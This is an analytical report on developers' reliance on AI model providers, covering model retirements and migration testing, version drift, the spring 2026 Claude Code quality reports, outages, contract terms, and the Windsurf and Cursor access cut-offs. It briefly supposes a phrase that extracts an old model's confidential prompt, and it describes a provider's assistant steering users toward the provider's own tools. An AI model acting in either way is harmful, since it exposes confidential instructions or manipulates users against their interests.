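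It then runs the old and new models on the same notes. In a migration checklist, the developer Arif recommends comparing how accurately the models extract information, how well they summarize long texts, how reliably they call tools, how long they take, and how much they cost. The company must do this, or at least save the old model's answers, while that model is still running, because it cannot generate those answers afterward.

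The old model passes on 470 notes and the new one on 465. The new model fails on 25 notes that the old one handled correctly and succeeds on 20 that the old one got wrong. If the models were equally good overall, chance would typically produce a difference of about seven (the square root of the 45 notes on which they disagree), so the difference of five is no evidence that the new model is worse. But in three of the 25 new failures, the model leaves out an allergy, and the company can't release the product until it has dealt with them.

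Some of the 25 failures may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. OpenAI's migration steps for GPT-6 remove such controls, Anthropic rejects them in the newest version of its API, and recent Gemini models ignore them. The company has to run each failed note several times on both models to find out which failures are not due to chance.

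Next the company rewrites the prompt, testing its attempts on 300 of the 500 notes and keeping the other 200 for a final check. If it tested every attempt on all 500, it might end up with a prompt that works on little besides those notes. It repeats the whole test, not only the failures, because a changed prompt can also break something that worked before.

Clinical staff then approve the new version, and hospitals may want to review it too. Finally, the company sends 5 percent of its traffic to the new model, watches for problems and gradually increases the share. It can return to the old model if something goes wrong, but only until the retirement date, so a company that releases its new version the day before has only a day to switch back.

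If testing takes two weeks, prompt repair three, clinical review three and customer approval four, the migration takes 84 days. That fits within the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, with about a week to spare, but not within Anthropic's 60 days unless the company overlaps the steps or starts before the notice arrives.

When a provider retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned models based on it. Sometimes it retires developers' tools as well. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers used to test models, and its system of stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. GPT-5 was due to follow 11 days later. Developers who relied on all three had to move their tests and prompts to other tools while also trying to use them to replace GPT-5.

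*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks and found large differences. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of answers to 50 easy programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A product that ran the code directly would have stopped working, even if the new version was no worse at programming.

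Those models are now very old, and newer ones are far more capable, but a model that is better overall can still be worse at a particular job. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained that Google had given three weeks' notice before retiring a small preview model, the only one that did a certain task reliably. Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers 90 percent of the time, by this developer's count from thousands of logs, and Gemini 3.1 was too expensive. A single complaint can't show how common this is, and better prompts might have helped, but it does explain why some developers don't welcome an upgrade.

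Changing the model's name in the code may not be enough to keep a product running. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash changed how software calls functions and controls the model's reasoning, and it removed the option of writing the start of the model's answer. Google still redirected requests for the old model to the new one, and told developers to review these changes. Another forced move may raise developers' costs. From December 15, 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October as its most capable model, to Gemini 4 Carbon. The price per token is the same, but Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, according to Releasebot.

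### Why a fixed version can still change

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the output also depends on how the provider runs the model. Different chips round numbers differently, and the software that chooses each next token can have bugs. The provider may also send a request to a wrongly configured server, change a default setting or add a safety filter that blocks some answers. Because a developer sees only the output, any of these can look like a change to the model itself.

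Anthropic described three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). From August 5, 2025, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic. A second fault sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third was a bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips. Anthropic's own tests did not catch the decline that users were reporting. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

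Developers can detect some of these changes by sending the same test requests to a pinned model every day and recording the scores, response times and refusals. A sudden drop in performance gives them a reason to switch to a backup, even though the tests don't show what caused it.

### The complaints about Claude in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude had gotten worse. Much of the criticism concerned Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), a news article, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing more than 234,000 tool calls. Some developers suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power from Opus to Claude Mythos and other new models.

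Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
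- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept doing this on every later turn, which, as Willison (2026) highlighted, made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

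The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. It said that the API was not affected and that it never intentionally degrades its models. If so, companies that used the API directly should not have been affected, but those that built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for making agents, were exposed to the same changes as Claude Code.

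This explanation is specific and fits the timing of many complaints. It also shows that users can be right about a decline a provider's tests have missed. But the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, and these three changes could not explain any decline developers saw when using Opus 4.6 directly through the API.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) treats the episode as an open question. Anthropic denied deliberately redirecting computing power. Besanson notes that the complaints would also fit an ordinary reallocation of capacity, a shortage while Anthropic was training a new model, changes in the benchmarks, or changes in what users were asking the model to do. Deliberate degradation to exploit customers who cannot easily leave is also possible, but the public evidence does not favor it over these explanations. Laurenzo's logs can show how Claude behaved in those sessions, but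 not how Anthropic was allocating its computing power.

Besanson proposes separating the causes by having auditors send identical requests through the provider's own product and its API at the same time of day for months, accounting for region, price tier and traffic. If both channels slowed down whenever demand was high, a shortage would be a likely explanation. If only the API got worse and stayed worse after demand fell, a shortage would be a less likely explanation. Auditors would also need the provider's records to find out whether anyone made the change on purpose. Nobody had such measurements for spring 2026.

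### Safety risks of changing models and of keeping them

A forced migration can make a product less safe. The hospital software company may have spent months learning which notes its old model gets wrong and adding checks for them. With the new model, it has to start looking for errors again, and it may not find the rarest ones within 60 days. Forwarding is worse, because the new model starts summarizing patients' notes as soon as the provider redirects requests to it, before the company has tested it.

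A newer model's filters may also stop security companies from analyzing malicious code that they could analyze with the old model. Anthropic runs a program, also offered on Google Cloud's enterprise platform, that lifts some default restrictions for verified organizations doing defensive work, but companies need approval first. When OpenAI announced the retirement of a preview of its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model, it recommended "the most capable cyber model available to you" as the replacement, so a customer's options depend on which models OpenAI lets it use.

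Keeping old models in service also has risks, because a service that never changes can't receive safety repairs. Suppose someone finds a phrase that makes an old model reveal confidential parts of its prompt, and the provider trains its next model to resist it. Every product that stays on the old model remains exposed. The provider could add a filter in front of the old model, but this might block legitimate requests, and the service would no longer behave exactly as it did when the developer tested it.

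Old models also use chips and staff time that could go to newer and possibly safer ones. But retiring them limits safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer study and compare retired models, and that retirement creates safety risks.

The providers' policies allow for compromise. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods when safety or compliance requires it. In September 2026, Google stopped new users from choosing the Gemini 2.5 models but let existing users keep their access, which prevented more products from becoming dependent on those models. An ordinary capacity shortage is a weaker reason for a short deadline than a dangerous flaw, because the provider can usually predict the shortage and a customer may be willing to pay for more time.

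### Outages

Unlike retirements, outages come without notice, and a fault at one provider can stop thousands of products at once. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and its video generator Sora were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's incident report, engineers had installed new monitoring software that made every machine in its large computing clusters send demanding requests to the system that manages them. The software had caused no trouble in a smaller test cluster, but in the large ones it overwhelmed the management system, and engineers then had difficulty getting in to remove the software.

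A developer with a second provider can send its requests there during an outage. If two providers are each down 0.5 percent of the time, a product that uses only one of them is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. A product that can switch between them would be unavailable for about 13 minutes a year if their failures were completely independent.

However, providers' failures are not completely independent. Many internet services rely on Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic and blocks attacks. On November 18, 2025, a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to recognize bots. The software that read the file could not handle the larger size and crashed across Cloudflare's network. This disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, although neither model was at fault. In the example above, a shared fault that stops both providers 0.1 percent of the time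 would add almost nine hours a year to the 13 minutes of downtime.

Even when only one provider fails, the backup provider may not have enough capacity, because many developers will try to switch at once. A company that normally sends little traffic to its backup may also have low rate limits there, and it needs prompts it has already tested on the backup model. During an outage, a translation app may be better off with an unfamiliar model than with none, while it may be safer for the hospital software to show the original note.

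### What the EU AI Act makes providers disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, to give up-to-date documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own duties under the Act.

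An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for using it, and information about the type and origin of its training data. Providers may protect trade secrets. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, also agree to answer justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

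This helps at the start of a migration, when a developer is deciding which models to test. It also addresses part of a problem that Williams and colleagues describe, which is that downstream developers who modify a model know too little about it to find and reduce the resulting risks. But the hospital software company cannot learn from a general account of a model's limitations how often the model misses an allergy in a discharge note.

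The article is much less useful once a product is running. It doesn't require providers to keep serving a model or to give a minimum notice before retiring it. Providers must update the documentation, but they don't have to warn customers before they change a server, a default setting or a filter. The article also doesn't require them to publish error rates or tell developers about outages. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the companies whose products use the model. Developers that want firm promises about notice or reliability have to get them in their contracts.

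## Changes of terms and cut-offs

Most developers accept a provider's standard contract, which gives the provider several ways to change, reduce or stop the service and leaves the developer little recourse. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, but a negotiated contract may give the provider a power that the standard one does not. OpenAI used such a power against Cursor in 2026.

### What the contracts allow

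The wording in this table comes from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, a revised version took effect on January 1, 2026, so some details may have changed.

| Power | Wording | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Either side may end the contract if the other "materially breaches this Agreement" | 30 days to fix the breach |
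| Non-renewal | Either side must give notice "at least thirty days before" the next term | None |
| Suspension | OpenAI may act to "prevent or terminate a Security Emergency", or when a customer breaks its rules | Reasonable efforts to give notice, but no notice where speed is necessary |
| New terms | Continued use "constitutes acceptance of the update" | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material |
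| New list prices | Effective "fourteen days after they are posted" | Prices in a customer's order form take precedence |
| Use of outputs | No developing AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Exceptions for some in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Regions | No use "outside of the Supported Countries and Territories" | OpenAI can change the list |
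| Change of owner | Either side may transfer the contract to a "successor to substantially all" of its business | 30 days' notice |
| Capacity | "token, throughput rate, or other limits" | Whatever the order form or OpenAI's documentation provides |

Suspension is more dangerous for a developer than termination because OpenAI can suspend the service the same day a customer breaks the agreement, but must allow 30 days to fix the breach before terminating. OpenAI can also suspend service in a "security emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably result in a security risk or in liability for OpenAI. It must try to keep such a suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

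Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow it to suspend a customer, regardless of the customer's conduct, if serving them would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". The terms also exclude any liability for the consequences.

Customers who dislike a change of terms can do little except leave. If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which is hardly enough time to test a replacement. A signed order form protects a customer from most changes to the agreement until the order expires, but an order placed through a web page does not. List prices can change even faster than terms, although Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, according to ConductAtlas, compared with OpenAI's 14.

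The limits on outputs mainly target distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, but they also affect ordinary developers. Suppose a customer support company has two years of answers from an OpenAI model and wants to train a cheaper model of its own on them. Under the agreement, the company owns those answers but may not use them to develop a model that competes with OpenAI's. This makes leaving OpenAI more expensive, because the company has to write new training examples or pay people to do it.

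Anthropic's ban goes further. Its Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service" without its express approval. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so on a literal reading the clause covers every independent coding tool built on Claude. Anthropic clearly doesn't enforce it that way, since it supplies both Cursor and GitHub. But the developer of such a tool still depends on Anthropic continuing to tolerate it, or on an approval that Anthropic might not renew.

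A change-of-control clause lets one side cancel a contract when someone takes over the other side. OpenAI's standard agreement had no such clause and allowed a customer to transfer the contract to a buyer. On this point, a small startup on standard terms could be safer than a large customer with a custom agreement, at least until the startup's contract ran out.

A developer that wrongly loses access has weak remedies. Under OpenAI's agreement, it generally can't recover lost profits, and it can recover at most what it paid over the previous 12 months. For the developer with a bill of $200,000 a month, that would be $2.4 million. These limits don't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Disputes go to private arbitration, which can begin only if 60 days of informal talks have failed, and a startup that has lost its main model might not survive that long.

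### Windsurf

Windsurf makes a code editor with AI built in, and in 2025 it listed Claude among its recommended models. In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it had been selling directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The decision affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

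Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. It could still buy some from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough to meet demand, so it stopped offering these models to free users and to people trying out its paid plan. Those users could keep using the models only with their own Anthropic API key, which also worked for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf temporarily cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch.

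Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons that week, mainly the reported purchase. Selling Claude to OpenAI, he said, would be "odd". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep OpenAI from getting text and code written by Claude.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers as part of a licensing agreement worth about $2.4 billion. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, then bought the rest of the company and announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

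Anthropic restored Windsurf's supply within about six weeks, just after OpenAI had dropped out of the deal to buy Windsurf, so ownership probably mattered more than the shortage. Anthropic may also have added capacity during those weeks, since Kaplan had mentioned new infrastructure from Amazon. But a general shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply rather than another customer's.

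Windsurf could do little to prepare. It lost its supply because of a sale that never closed, and a week was far too short for the kind of migration described in the previous section. The leading models were already close in quality, so Windsurf had an adequate substitute for many tasks. But programmers generally considered Claude the best at writing code, and Windsurf's competitors could still offer it.

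### Cursor and OpenAI

In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February, so the purchase put a major OpenAI customer under the same owner as an OpenAI rival. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July, and the deal closed on August 14.

On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the custom agreement allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, which was 76 days. November 12 was 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests that the contract set a 90-day limit. Cursor would keep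 access to existing models until then but would not get any future ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI said it acted because it distrusted the new owner. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service, and linked to a news report about xAI's use of distillation. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and praised its team.

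The concern about distillation was plausible. As IDC (2026), a market research firm, pointed out, Cursor produces a large volume of OpenAI outputs concentrated on writing, debugging and reviewing code, which could be valuable for training Grok. The shutoff would probably have reduced the amount of OpenAI output passing through SpaceX's systems, but it would not have ended it. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, paying OpenAI directly, and Cursor's servers assemble the prompts even for those customers.

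OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, estimated that OpenAI handled about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic and said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Anthropic kept supplying Cursor.

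The 5 percent figure is an average, so it understates the threat to a team that had built its work around an OpenAI model. Such a team would have had to change models or set up its own account. The figure also dates from before Astra's release, so it doesn't reflect how many programmers would want the new model. Withholding Astra could therefore have done more harm than removing the older models.

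European law offered Cursor little help. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers help customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider wants to drop them.

On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline and kept its models available in Cursor. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, would keep OpenAI's models and get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement also strengthened the protections governing how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies but did not explain what had changed.

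Press accounts such as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describe a negotiated settlement, not a ruling by a court or regulator. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May, was a separate dispute about OpenAI's restructuring.

The settlement is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because a company worried about misuse would want stronger protections before it resumed normal supply. It is also consistent with OpenAI having used Astra to negotiate better terms. In either case, OpenAI could supply Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, so ending the contract was not the only way to address its concern. A smaller developer might not have been able to negotiate a second agreement.

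### Rival laboratories as users

Providers also stop rival laboratories from using their models. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, Wired reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

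In January 2026, xAI employees lost access to Claude in Cursor. In a memo published by the journalist Kylie Robison, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. Wu expected a temporary drop in productivity but also saw a reason for xAI to build its own coding tools. Cursor continued to offer Claude to its other customers. The case shows that a provider can influence whom a downstream developer serves while still supplying that developer.

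Anthropic has not responded consistently when rivals have moved to buy its customers. It withdrew capacity from Windsurf when OpenAI was expected to buy it, but kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX, the owner of xAI, bought it. Anthropic may have had more capacity by then, or more to lose from cutting off Cursor, which was a much larger business. A developer considering an offer from an AI company can't infer from these two cases how Anthropic would respond.

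### Tools that used consumer subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude to individuals for a flat monthly fee and to developers by the token. A heavy user can get far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. A hypothetical programmer who pays $200 a month might use tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API. Some independent coding tools, including the open-source OpenCode, let people sign in with their Claude subscriptions and made their requests look as if they came from Claude Code.

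In January 2026, Anthropic blocked these requests without warning. It said that such tools violated its terms and created unusual traffic, which made it harder to diagnose faults and help users. Its filters also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic reversed those bans.

This was more a change in price than a refusal to supply, since the same tools could still use Claude with an API key. In the example, though, the programmer would have to pay $1,000 a month to keep using OpenCode as before, or $200 to move to Claude Code. Anthropic had never agreed to sell subscriptions for use in other companies' tools, so the makers of those tools had no right to expect the arrangement they relied on. Even so, the difference in price gave Claude Code a considerable advantage.

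### Companies with Chinese owners

Providers have long refused to sell in certain countries, and OpenAI's agreement bases this restriction on where a customer uses the service. On September 5, 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the owned company operates, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent.

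Anthropic argued that the Chinese government could require such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. It also worried that they could use Claude to develop military applications or train competing models through distillation. The first argument has some force for a subsidiary that handles sensitive data but is weaker for one that makes a recipe app, and the rule covers both. An ownership threshold is at least easy to apply and doesn't require Anthropic to judge each company's intentions.

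Developers can lose access under this rule without changing anything about their products. If a Chinese company buys 60 percent of a European translation startup, the startup has to replace Claude even if its staff, servers and customers stay where they are. Its founders would need to consider this before accepting the offer, and Chinese investors may have to offer more than other buyers to make up for it.

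### Action against distillation

A company distills a model by sending it many questions, storing the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. It does not need the original model's parameters. Laboratories can legitimately use the technique to train smaller models from their own large ones, but providers object when competitors use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

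In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This activity would have violated Anthropic's ban on training competitors, as well as its regional rules, since it does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic responded with better detection and stricter checks on some types of accounts. That month, OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee.

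By Anthropic's numbers, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would not stand out among ordinary business customers. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or coordinated timing. But an honest company that tests its product by sending thousands of similar coding problems from several accounts could look suspicious too. Because a provider can suspend a customer before the facts are clear, a false alarm could take the product offline while the company tries to prove its innocence.

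### Comparing the cases

| Case | Notice | Stated reason | Rival product | Substitutes | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than a week | Expected purchase by OpenAI; scarce capacity | Claude Code | Gemini; users' own keys; some hosted Claude | Free and trial users lost direct access |
| Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Public announcement | Security, legal risk and distillation | Chinese models, in some cases | Open-weight models; other providers where allowed | Loss of access; effect on products unclear |
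| xAI staff using Cursor, January 2026 | None reported | Policy on competitors, according to xAI | Grok | Grok and Cursor's other models | xAI expected lower productivity |
| Tools using Claude subscriptions, January 2026 | None | Breach of terms; unusual traffic | Claude Code | Claude at API prices | Higher costs; some mistaken bans |
| Alleged distillation, February 2026 | Not known | Copying of Claude's abilities | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax models | The companies' own models | No reported harm to ordinary developers |
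| Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days, then an extension | Distrust of SpaceX | Codex and Grok | Claude, Gemini and Grok; users' own keys | Late access to Astra; no shutoff |

Windsurf is the clearest example of a downstream developer losing an important input at short notice. Cursor had more time and more alternatives, and it kept its existing models throughout. There is no public measure of lost sales or switching costs in either case. Windsurf's sale also makes its losses hard to estimate, because customers who left that summer may have been reacting to its leaders' departure.

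Four of the six cases involved tools for programmers. That may mean providers are more likely to restrict developers in markets where they have their own products. But programmers are also among the heaviest users of AI and quickly complain in public when a tool stops working. If a provider refused to give a small insurance software company more capacity, it would probably not make the news.

Contracts make such refusals even harder to find. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars either party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A developer that complains publicly about losing access may therefore break a contract it wants to keep. Private arbitration leaves no public court record, and a startup hoping for a higher rate limit has reason not to criticize its provider.

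Journalists have even less reason to report on the thousands of developers who have used the same models for years without a dispute. A new developer therefore can't tell from half a dozen known cases how likely a cut-off is. If providers published how many business customers they suspended, refused or declined to renew each year, developers could estimate the risk and see whether it was higher for companies that competed with the provider.

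## Providers that compete with their own customers

Most of the public disputes over model access involve coding tools, which the largest providers all sell. Anthropic launched Claude Code in May 2025, and by February 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $2.5 billion, according to Besanson. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, says Claude Code now works in the terminal, in code editors and in the cloud, and also writes documentation, analyzes data and creates files. Anthropic has added Claude Security, still in beta, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Anthropic therefore now competes with startups that use Claude to build and sell code security reviews.

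Providers also compete with their customers in office software. In March 2026, Microsoft added Claude to the agents in Word, Excel and PowerPoint and previewed Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's agent technology. By then, Microsoft had about 15 million paid Copilot seats, and Google had more than 8 million for Gemini Enterprise. SpaceX expanded by acquiring Cursor, and OpenAI tried to do the same with Windsurf.

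Providers differ in how much they rely on selling access to their models. Besanson estimates that in early 2026 OpenAI got about two thirds of its revenue from ChatGPT and one third from its API, while Anthropic got about 80 percent from business and API customers. A provider that depends on API sales has more to lose if developers stop trusting it.

### The case that harming customers does not pay

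Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company controls the only usable model. Running it costs $3 a month per user, the rest of a coding tool costs $5, and users will pay $20. If several independent developers compete to make the tool, the provider can charge them $15 per user and keep $12 after costs. If it shuts them out and sells the same tool itself for $20, it also keeps $12 after costs, so it gains nothing by competing with them.

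The provider earns more when an independent developer makes a better tool than its own. If users would pay $24 for that tool, the provider can charge $19 for access and keep $16, so shutting the developer out would cost it $4 per user. Economists call this the single monopoly profit argument, and scholars associated with the University of Chicago, such as Robert Bork, used it to argue that courts should rarely object to vertical integration. By this argument, the provider has no reason to favor its own application over a better one, but in the example it still takes all the profit and leaves none for the developer.

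The argument holds only if a provider can collect the whole profit through the access price. Model providers usually can't, because they publish one price per token for developers with very different products. Suppose a provider charges $6 per user because a higher price would drive away the makers of cheaper apps. It then earns $3 on each user of an independent coding tool, but it could earn $12 by getting rid of the independent tools and selling its own for $20. Negotiated contracts let providers tailor prices to some large customers, which weakens this motive but doesn't remove it.

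Competition among model providers keeps the price of access down, which makes selling access less profitable relative to selling the provider's own application. A provider therefore has more reason to harm customers that compete with that application. But it is also less able to harm them, because a customer such as a coding tool can switch to another provider.

A provider may also fear that a customer will become a rival supplier. Cursor began by reselling other companies' models and now has its own, so a provider might accept lower profits today to keep such a customer from growing. Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the 1990s had a similar motive, because Netscape threatened to make Windows less necessary. Owning the application can also give a provider useful data. For example, a coding tool records which suggestions programmers accept, and that may help the provider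 train its next model.

### Raising rivals' costs

In articles published in 1983 and 1987, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, without selling below cost or driving anyone out of business. A rival that has to spend more or offer a worse product loses some customers, and the company can also raise its own price a little.

This can be profitable for a provider even when refusing to supply a rival would not be. In the earlier example, a provider earns $6 a month in API profit on each user of a rival coding tool and $15 on each subscriber to its own. If it cuts off a rival with 100,000 users, 40,000 of them must switch to its own tool for it to break even, and the rival will probably change models and keep most of them.

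Now suppose the provider slows the rival's service slightly, but not enough to make switching worthwhile. If 10,000 users leave and half choose the provider's tool, the provider loses $60,000 in API profit and gains $75,000 in subscriptions. It still collects $540,000 a month from the users who stayed. In a companion essay to the formal model, Besanson and Marcelo Celani cite research on competing ecosystems in which a dominant firm does best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because it benefits from the variety they bring.

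A developer that competes with its model provider may never find out if the provider slows its requests. The developer can measure how long an answer took but cannot see where its request stood in the queue, and a chip shortage or a new safety check could equally explain the delay.

A provider that runs a popular assistant can also steer users toward its own products. When someone asks the assistant to prepare a contract, it may call the provider's drafting tool instead of a better one from an independent company. Besanson predicts more steering where the provider's application is more profitable, where users are less attentive, and where outsiders can't see how the assistant chooses tools. Microsoft is a partial counterexample, since it added Claude to Copilot despite its long partnership with OpenAI.

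### A model of unequal service

Besanson sets out the trade-off formally. One provider sells access to a number of equally good independent applications and also sells its own. It sets the access fee and the quality of service for itself and for the others, where quality covers speed, reliability, context limits and features. The independent developers then decide whether to enter, how much work to put into their products, and what to charge. The quality of each application is

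Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where *q* is the quality of the model service, *e* is the developer's own effort, and α is the weight of the service. With α at 0.8, a fall of 0.1 in service quality lowers the application's quality by 0.08, and the developer would have to raise its effort by 0.4 to make up for it. Developers do the reverse in the model. Worse service costs them users, each improvement then earns them less, and they put in less work.

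The provider gives itself better service than its rivals when

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q_i

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Weight of the model service in an application's quality |
| m | The provider's margin on its own application, its price minus its cost |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's application |
| s | Market share of each rival application |
| p | Fee that each active rival pays for access |
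| ρ | Probability that a rival enters and buys from the provider |
| η | Percentage by which that probability falls when service quality falls by 1 percent |
| q_i | Quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 |

The left side is the extra profit the provider makes on its own application, and the right side is the access income it loses because fewer rivals stay. The gap in service quality equals the left side minus the right, divided by γ, which measures how steeply the cost of service rises with quality.

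A higher access fee makes the gap smaller, because the provider then loses more revenue when a rival leaves. This is a version of the single monopoly profit argument. A cap on API prices could therefore lead a provider to degrade service unless someone also monitored quality.

However, the gap is a poor measure of harm. The term (1 − s_U) represents users the provider attracts by improving its own application, and *s* represents users it captures by making one rival's application worse. If the provider has half the market and 20 rivals share the rest equally, (1 − s_U) is 0.5 and *s* is 0.025. About 95 percent of the left side then comes from the provider's reward for improving its own application, which benefits its users.

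The model also assumes that each rival pays the provider a flat fee. A rival that loses half its users but stays in business still pays the same amount, whereas under token pricing the provider would lose API income with every user who left. The flat-fee assumption therefore overstates how much a provider gains from hurting its customers.

### Checking the numbers for Google

Besanson applies the formula to four companies and reports a service gap of about 0.27 for Google, the largest of the four, with a range from 0.20 to 0.33. The published inputs are γ = 1, p = 0.15, and ρ = η = 0.5. For Google, α = 0.8, *m* = 0.40, and there are 20 rivals.

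These inputs cannot produce that result. The 20 rivals together can hold at most the market share that Google does not, so *s* is at most (1 − s_U)/20. The left side is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.40 × 1.05 × s_U × (1 − s_U). Since s_U × (1 − s_U) is at most 0.25, the left side is at most 0.084. The gap must be smaller still, because the formula subtracts a positive number from the left side.

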